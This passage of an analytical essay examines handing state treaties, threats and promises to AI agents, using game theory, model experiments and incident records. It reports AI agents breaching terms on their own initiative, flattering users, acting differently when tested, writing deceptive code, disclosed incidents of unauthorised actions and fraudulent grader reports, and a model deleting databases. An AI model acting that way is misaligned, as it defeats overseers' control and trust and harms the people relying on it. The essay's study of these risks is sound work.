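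Each agent first interprets the treaty for itself. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss having it apply the standard rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or having the treaty include special rules and set up its own tribunal. They favour having independent human experts make the final decision. Even so, two governments' agents might interpret the same sentence differently, especially if the treaty has equally authoritative versions in several languages. A more detailed treaty would reduce this risk. AI agents can consult very long documents, so negotiators could write separate obligations for individual military bases or undersea cables, though governments may not be able to agree on so much detail.

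The proposal's main practical attraction is less intrusive inspection. To check compliance with an ordinary treaty on the use of AI, inspectors might have to watch what a government tells its agents to do, which could expose military secrets. If the limits are built into the agents, inspectors can examine the agents without seeing the government's instructions. They would still have to confirm that the government is using the agents they examined.

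It is less clear that the agents would interpret treaties honestly. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading moot court in international law. The judges gave them average to superior scores, including a few that were nearly perfect, but found their substantive analysis weak. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis ran another test, in which models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law but did not use that method in their own answers. Instead, they searched the literature in general and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups.

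Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent may choose an interpretation that suits its own government. Some behave differently when they detect a test. Maas and Olasunkanmi considered the agents of 2025 too unreliable for the task. Models have since become much more capable, but an agent with greater legal skill can also produce a more convincing excuse for a breach.

Governments might accept such an agent without understanding its reasoning. They could test it until both sides were satisfied with its answers, much as people assess a judge's integrity by the consistency of their rulings. Testing would be easier for a treaty with many routine cases than for a promise that matters only once, in a crisis unlike any of the tests.

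The law on responsibility is also unsettled. If an agent breaches a treaty on its own initiative, its government may be able to deny that the breach was an act of state. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that international law should attribute the agent's actions to the state that deploys it. The state would then face the ordinary consequences of breaking a treaty.

### Repairing damage that AI itself causes

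O'Keefe argues that AI agents without legal limits would make agreements harder to reach. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their future profits so that neither has to race ahead without proper safety measures. One company then builds an agent whose only goal is to enrich that company's shareholders. The agent could secretly earn money outside the company and send it directly to the shareholders, leaving the other company with nothing to claim. If the other company expects this, it will not sign the agreement.

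States that delegate to AI risk losing the human officials who now make breaches difficult. Some officials refuse illegal orders, others leak them to the press, and many worry about foreign sanctions or prosecution under a later government. An AI agent loyal only to its government has none of these reasons to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

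Such an agent might even break a treaty without an order, because it calculated that its government would benefit. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the breach and might assume that it had. Even a government that meant to keep its word would then find it harder to convince them of that.

Some of the credibility a government gains from treaty-following AI therefore only replaces what it lost by using unrestricted agents. Suppose other states put the chance that a government would keep a treaty at 80 percent when people did the work, and lower their estimate to 60 percent when it uses unrestricted agents. If treaty-following agents raise the estimate to 85 percent, 20 of the 25 percentage points gained restore the original level, and only 5 are an improvement on it. Recovering those 20 points may still be a good reason to adopt the system, since governments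 are unlikely to stop using agents altogether.

### Programs that read each other

When two states promise each other restraint, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose both are deciding whether to build a dangerous weapon. The payoffs below follow a standard prisoner's dilemma, with the first state's payoff listed first.

| | Second state holds back | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
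| First state holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First state builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Building is better for each state whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that the outcome can change if each side hands its decision to a program that can read the other side's program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest example, a program that holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own and builds otherwise. If both states submit this program, both hold back and each gets 3. If one state submits anything else, the other's program builds, and the state that switched gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by switching alone, which makes this a program equilibrium.

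The arrangement needs no court, voters or third party to punish a breach. Unlike an unconditional promise, it also protects each state from being the only one to hold back. But it does not guarantee cooperation. If both states submit programs that always build, neither can gain by switching alone, so that is an equilibrium too.

Exact matching is fragile, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, because one extra character in the code is enough to end cooperation. Later researchers therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this with the proof checker Lean.

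Both designs assume that the code each program reads is the code that will run, and that the program controls what the state does. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes to the code after inspection among the difficulties. With the payoffs above, a state that secretly swaps its program gets 5 if the other side misses the change and 1 if it notices, so the swap benefits the state only if the chance of going undetected is above one half. If being the only state with the weapon were worth 50 instead of 5, a chance of just over 4 percent would be enough, so the power-shift problem affects mutual promises as well.

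Duclaux and colleagues prove a stronger result for the extreme case in which each side can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently. Both states then build as they would have without the programs. Testing a program without reading it does not rule out such a substitution, because the program can behave well in every test and differently in an untested situation.

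Programs can sometimes cooperate without full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program that received only partial evidence about their partners. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they estimated at least an 80 percent chance that their partner was suitable. Every population ended in mutual defection when the evidence removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about a partner's type, and in full cooperation when it removed 48 percent. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, but the results suggest that a small loss of access for inspectors could end cooperation abruptly.

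### Tests with language models

Language models can now write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner over ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. These strategies came from a public research library, though, and a state that wanted to cheat would write code to mislead its readers.

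Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs and play against each other, with instructions to cooperate, to deceive or just to maximise their score. The deceptive players wrote misleading code but did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which players would spread over time, populations of cooperative players and populations of deceptive ones were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, players that maximised their score displaced both. Cooperation was therefore possible when players could read each other's code, but it was not the usual result.

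Some models will cooperate on much weaker evidence. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models only how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and stopped cooperating above that. Gemini and Claude models responded to the score even when it was random noise. A government would not want its agent to keep or abandon a promise because of a meaningless number, so it would have to test how the agent judged evidence as well as whether it was willing to cooperate.

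Another experiment, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares delegation with some of the older tools. Six models played four games in which each player gains by defecting but all would do better if everyone cooperated. The models' average payoffs are shown below, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
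| No help | 7 |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 23 to 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| Delegation to a mediator whose plan is public | 70 |
| Contracts with automatic payments | 80 |

The mediator resembles a machine-held commitment. Players could delegate their decision to it, and it acted for them according to how many others had also delegated. It did far better than reputation and somewhat better than repeated play. But when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, repeated play, mediation and contracts all reached 99 or 100. The mediator's advantage over repeated play therefore came mostly from weaker players, and governments that already deal with each other often might gain little from one. The mediator in the games was also guaranteed to follow its published plan, but real states would have to prove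 to each other that theirs would.

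## Accidents, badly written terms and lock-in

In the games with a mediator, the plan always ran correctly and suited the situation. A real machine may act when nothing has happened to trigger it, or do exactly what its terms require when neither side wants it to. The added credibility has to outweigh those risks, and the crisis game from the first section offers a rough way to compare them.

### The break-even point

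Suppose that a rival challenges the defender with probability c each year. Without a machine, the defender gives way and loses 10, so its average loss is 10c a year. With a machine that nobody can stop, the defender ends up in a war and loses 100 if a rival challenges anyway, with yearly probability d, or if the machine acts on a false trigger, with yearly probability e. The average loss is then 100(d + e) a year, so the machine lowers the defender's average loss only if d + e is less than c/10.

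If c is 10 percent, d and e together must stay below 1 percent a year. If 8 percent of challengers attack regardless of what they believe, as in an earlier version of the game, their attacks account for 0.8 percentage points of that limit. That leaves less than 0.2 points for false triggers by the machine, or fewer than one every 500 years on average.

The limit depends heavily on what the state stands to lose and on how safe it already is.

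| Situation | Yearly chance of a challenge without the machine | Loss from giving way | Loss from war | d + e must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original game | 10% | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| Older tools already deter most challenges | 2% | 10 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Giving way would be a disaster | 10% | 50 | 100 | 5% |
| The war would be nuclear | 10% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

A state with strong alliances and a good reputation has little left to gain from a machine, so it should tolerate very little risk. A state that would lose half as much by giving way as by fighting can reasonably accept a much less reliable machine. For a nuclear threat over a modest stake, the limit is one war in 10,000 years.

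### What nobody can yet measure

No government knows c, d or e for its own case. Governments can't count the challenges that rivals considered and dropped, and d depends on how rivals would react to a kind of device that no state has yet announced. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considers it too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how advances in algorithms will affect nuclear stability.

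Engineers would need about 600 years of operation without a false trigger to be 95 percent confident that e, the yearly chance of one, is below 0.5 percent. They could simulate that many years in an afternoon, but the simulations would show only how the machine handles the false alarms its testers thought of.

The record of existing AI agents gives some idea of the difficulty. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its models ignored instructions or acted without authorisation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most took place in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. In some cases, a model's written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, followed by a justification for continuing. The automated checks were also unreliable. One AI grader marked some improperly obtained answers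 as correct, and another tried to submit fraudulent reports.

These incidents don't yield a value for e. Nobody outside the company knows how many tasks ran without trouble, and the agents had far more freedom than a device built to watch one border would need. OpenAI has also since tightened its security and monitoring. The public record is incomplete too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled its database *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly from public reports, and says it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or kept to themselves.

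The delay in discovery is the more useful finding for a state. If a fault goes unnoticed for three months, a company can still apologise and repair it, but a state that has delegated a threat to an AI may first learn of the fault when the system carries out the attack.

Horowitz gives two reasons to expect real machines to be riskier than an engineer's average. Militaries that trust their ability to retaliate after a first strike have little need for dangerous automation, so the states most tempted by it are those with vulnerable forces. People also tend to overrate a new technology at first and underrate it after it disappoints them. If rivals go through the same cycle, they will find a machine most convincing when it is new, which is also when its owner is most likely to underestimate e.

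### Four failures and the ways out of them

Threats and promises that people carry out go wrong too, but the older tools usually leave somebody in a position to stop.

| What goes wrong | Way out with an audience cost | Way out with a treaty | Way out with a hostage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is false | Yes: the leader can wait, and voters tend to forgive a false alarm | Yes: governments can consult before they act | Usually: the holder can investigate first |
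| The trigger is real, but the terms did not foresee the case | Yes: the leader can explain the exception | Yes: the parties can agree on a sensible reading | Yes, if the holder accepts the explanation |
| Someone deceives the sensors | Only if the leader sees through it | Only if governments check in time | Only if the holder has no wish to keep the hostage |
| Two states' commitments conflict | Yes, at a price: one leader backs down and pays it | Yes: one state uses a loophole or breaks the treaty | Yes, at a price: one state forfeits its hostage |

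The best-known false trigger occurred in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Depp and Scharre (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that he thought the number of missiles was suspiciously low, and that ground radars had not picked them up. A programmer could have written both checks into a rule, but only by thinking of them beforehand.

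A badly written term can trigger the wrong response even when all the sensors are right. On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a Soviet-designed missile landed in a Polish village and killed two people. Suppose NATO had delegated its promise to defend its members to a machine, with instructions to hit Russian launchers as soon as a missile from the war killed anyone on allied territory. The condition would have been met, and the machine would have attacked. But by the next day Poland and NATO had concluded that the missile was probably a stray Ukrainian one fired in defence. NATO had waited, and its treaty had not required it to act sooner.

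A simple device cannot interpret its terms, and Leskelä adds that the less its designers understand the other players, the harder it is to choose the right trigger. A more capable AI could consider what the drafters meant, as a judge would, but it might not make exceptions in the right cases. *Treaty-Following AI* cites an experiment with a simulated war crimes appeal, in which precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students behaved the same way, while professional judges did not. Indifference to sympathy is useful when a state asks for an exception it doesn't deserve, but it might have been fatal in the Polish case.

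Negotiators could also use AI to search a draft for gaps before signing it. But *Treaty-Following AI* reports that in 2025 models could not reliably find hidden weaknesses in legal frameworks. Newer models are probably better at this, which would also help rivals who use them to look for loopholes.

### When someone forges the trigger

Patell and Guest consider how either side might fool a weapon that fires only in defence. Horowitz adds that a third country that would benefit from a war between two others could forge the signal that starts it. The usual protection is to require two independent kinds of evidence. Depp and Scharre note that the United States confirms a missile attack with two sensing methods, such as satellites and ground-based radars. They ask whether it should also use two AI systems with different algorithms and training data.

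Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm helps less if both sensors can fail together. Suppose one sensor gives a false alarm once a year, and the other wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of them. The machine would then act on a false alarm once in 1,000 years, well within the limit in the original game. If 1 false alarm in 50 has a cause that affects both sensors, the machine would act on one about every 48 years, far outside that limit. An enemy who wants to trigger the machine will look for such a cause. Preventing it from acting is easier than with one sensor, because an enemy only has to blind either of the two.

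People can also be deceived or make honest mistakes, and leaving a decision to them prevents a mistaken response only if they choose to hold back. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never happened. President Johnson ordered air strikes that night, although the commander on the scene had already expressed doubts.

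### Two machines that cannot both have their way

In 2011 two Amazon booksellers let software set their prices for the same out-of-print textbook on flies. One program kept its price just below the other seller's, while the other kept its price about 27 percent above the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they pushed the price past $23 million before anyone noticed.

States could do something similar with better intentions. Suppose one country's machine expels any foreign warship from a strait the country claims, while another country's machine sends a warship to escort every merchant ship through that strait. Each government can describe its own rule as defensive.

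A small game shows why states might end up here even if they see the danger. Two states dispute the strait, and each decides whether to bind itself with a machine. Each pair of payoffs lists the first state's payoff first.

| | Second state stays free | Second state binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| First state stays free | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| First state binds itself | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If each state can see whether the other has bound itself, the second to act will stay free, so both hurry to be first and are more likely to write bad terms or test the software poorly. If they decide at the same time or in secret, the game has an equilibrium in which each binds itself with a probability of 10 percent. In 1 dispute out of 100, both bind themselves and they fight. Across all disputes, each state loses 1 on average, whereas each would have had 0 if neither could buy a machine.

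Public threats can trap two leaders in the same way, as in Fearon's model of crises. But audience costs usually build up over days or weeks while both governments watch, and either leader can still choose humiliation over war. Publishing a machine's terms before switching it on would give other states a similar chance to spot a conflict, but it wouldn't help with machines that a government keeps secret.

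### Lock-in

A commitment can work as intended and still outlast the reasons for it. In 1954 the United States signed a treaty to defend the government in Taiwan. In December 1978 President Carter, who was about to recognise the government in Beijing instead, gave the one year's notice required to end the treaty. Many in Congress thought he was wrong. If the commitment had been delegated to an irrevocable machine, there would have been no decision to debate, because no later president could have changed the policy.

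If the reasons for a commitment have a 3 percent chance of disappearing each year, the chance that it has become pointless or harmful after 20 years is about 46 percent. In that case, a later government will resent the permanence that reassured a rival at the start.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that once AI can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human, it will be feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. One such goal they mention is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is similar to a treaty that AI upholds.

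Their argument has three parts. Digital error correction can preserve a detailed statement of goals without loss, and copies in many places protect it from accidents. The institution can use other AI systems to correct those that have drifted from the goals, either by starting a fresh copy of the original system to judge a new situation or by letting many copies vote. Finally, an institution with uncontested military and economic power could stop anyone from overthrowing it.

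*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that such stability is feasible, and it assumes that most of the world's major powers agree to set up the institution. A machine belonging to one state among many would not last a million years, since a lost war or a revolution could end it, but 30 years would be long enough for it to do serious harm.

Fresh copies of the original system would help with badly written terms, because they could predict what the drafters would have wanted in a case nobody foresaw. Even perfect predictions would not fix lock-in, because the government of 2060 would still be bound by what the negotiators wanted in 2030.

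Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that pass a constraint on to their successors, an idea they consider risky. It has the same defect. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on the constraint, the constraint has an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 generations, and so does any mistake in it. Better engineering would make the constraint more likely to last, along with its mistakes.

Some permanence is worth having. Finnveden and colleagues point out that liberal democracy may need certain kinds of stability to survive. Constitutions already bind people who never voted for them, though most include a procedure for changing them. The designers of a machine would have to decide which changes to allow without giving the state an easy way to break its word.

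### A human veto

The obvious protection against a false trigger is a person who can stop the machine. If that person is the leader, however, the leader can also use the veto to back out of the commitment, so delegation adds credibility only to the extent that using the veto would hurt the leader politically.

An officer who may judge only whether the alarm is genuine reduces credibility much less. Suppose the officer stops 99 percent of false alarms but also, through error or dread, 80 percent of real responses. The veto then divides e by 100, and the remaining 20 percent chance of war still deters a challenger with 10 to gain, though not one with 50.

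The arrangement also fails if the government can phone the officer and order a halt, which it could do whenever the threat was meant to defend an ally.

The officer also might not catch the false alarms. Depp and Scharre describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a system passively for hours and then spot its mistake. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, with humans in the loop both times. Horowitz replies that militaries have strong reasons to train operators against this bias, and that faster detection could give them more time to think. If the training fails, human control serves the state badly, because a hurried operator lets the false alarm through while a leader with a day to reflect cancels the real threat.

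### Expiry dates and notice

An expiry date limits the damage from any mistake. If the chance of a false trigger is 0.5 percent a year, the cumulative chance is about 1.5 percent over three years and 14 percent over thirty. The commitment keeps its full strength until the last day, but only against rivals that won't wait for it to expire. A challenger that wants territory can wait three years for it, much as an aggressive state could wait to recover a deposit from escrow.

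A notice period works better for threats. If either government must give a year's notice to end the arrangement, as with the Taiwan treaty, a leader who faces a challenge cannot escape by giving notice, because a crisis usually lasts days or weeks. The threat therefore loses almost no credibility during a crisis, and a later government can still end the arrangement.

The same clause is much weaker in a promise by a state that may become dominant. Its rival needs assurance for decades, and a year's warning is useful only if the rival could catch up or defend itself within that year. The notice might provoke the preventive attack that the promise was meant to avert. A longer notice period would reassure the rival more, but it would constrain later governments by just as much. Neither an expiry date nor a notice period protects against a false alarm while the commitment is in force.

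### Amendment by both sides

A machine could also be built to change its terms only if both states agree. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for a similar institution, one that is stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. Allowing changes by agreement makes mutual promises only slightly less credible. In the weapons game from the previous section, two states that both hold back get 3 each, while one that builds alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The state that would end up with 0 will refuse to release its rival. The rival can't compensate it for agreeing, because building alone gains the rival only 2 while the other state loses 3. Both will agree to a change only when both gain from it, which is roughly when the old terms no longer make sense.

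The United States and Panama did this without a machine. A 1903 treaty gave the United States control of the Canal Zone "in perpetuity". After decades of Panamanian resentment and deadly riots in 1964, the two governments signed new treaties in 1977, and Panama took over the canal at the end of 1999.

The same clause destroys the credibility of a threat. Once the challenger has acted, both sides prefer that the defender give way, so both will sign the amendment. A challenger that foresees this can seize what it wants and then propose new terms. The clause can't serve as a joint emergency stop for false alarms either, because both sides would want to stop the machine just as much after a successful challenge.

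A state could instead give the second signature to the ally it has promised to protect. The ally loses if the threat lapses, so it has a reason to refuse to sign, unless it fears that a war would be fought on its territory. This increases lock-in, since Taiwan, for example, would hardly have agreed in 1978 to end its defense treaty with the United States.

Joint amendment has limits for promises too. If being the only state with the weapon were worth 50, that state could pay the other a large sum to consent to an amendment. The other would be no worse off, although neighbouring countries might be. A state that had already become dominant might threaten the other into signing instead of paying it.

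### Penalties that someone can undo

The last remedy is to change how the machine responds to a challenge. Suppose it imposes automatic sanctions, from which each side loses 15, instead of starting a war. The defender then loses 15 from a false trigger and 25 from a challenge that goes ahead, because it also loses the thing in dispute. With c at 10 percent, the machine leaves the defender better off if 25d + 15e is below 1. If challenges (d) still occur in 2 percent of years, the defender is better off as long as false triggers (e) occur in fewer than about 3 percent of years. With a machine that starts a war, that rate of challenges would leave the defender worse off even if there were no false triggers.

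But a threat of sanctions has to be much more credible than a threat of war. A challenger with 10 to gain and 15 to lose holds back only if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 2 in 3, compared with 1 in 11 for war. If it has 50 to gain, sanctions of this size won't deter it even if they are certain. Iran faced a credible automatic penalty in 2025 and accepted it.

When a machine penalises its own state for breaking a promise of restraint, the penalty can build up over time. Suppose that locking a set of data centres costs their owner 50 a month. Locking them for a year costs 600, enough to offset a gain of 500 from breaking the promise, but a false alarm corrected after a month costs only 50. Destroying the data centres would cost the full amount even if the alarm was false. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a monitor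 of AI incidents, describes a small-scale example from summer 2026, in which the model misinterpreted users' instructions and permissions and deleted whole databases. If it had only locked them, the owners could have got them back.

Somebody must still decide when to release the assets. If the owner can do it alone, the owner will lose no more from a real breach than from a false alarm. If the rival has to agree, it may prefer to keep the data centres offline. A panel with a neutral majority would avoid both problems, but the two states would have to trust it, and a dominant state might be able to intimidate it.
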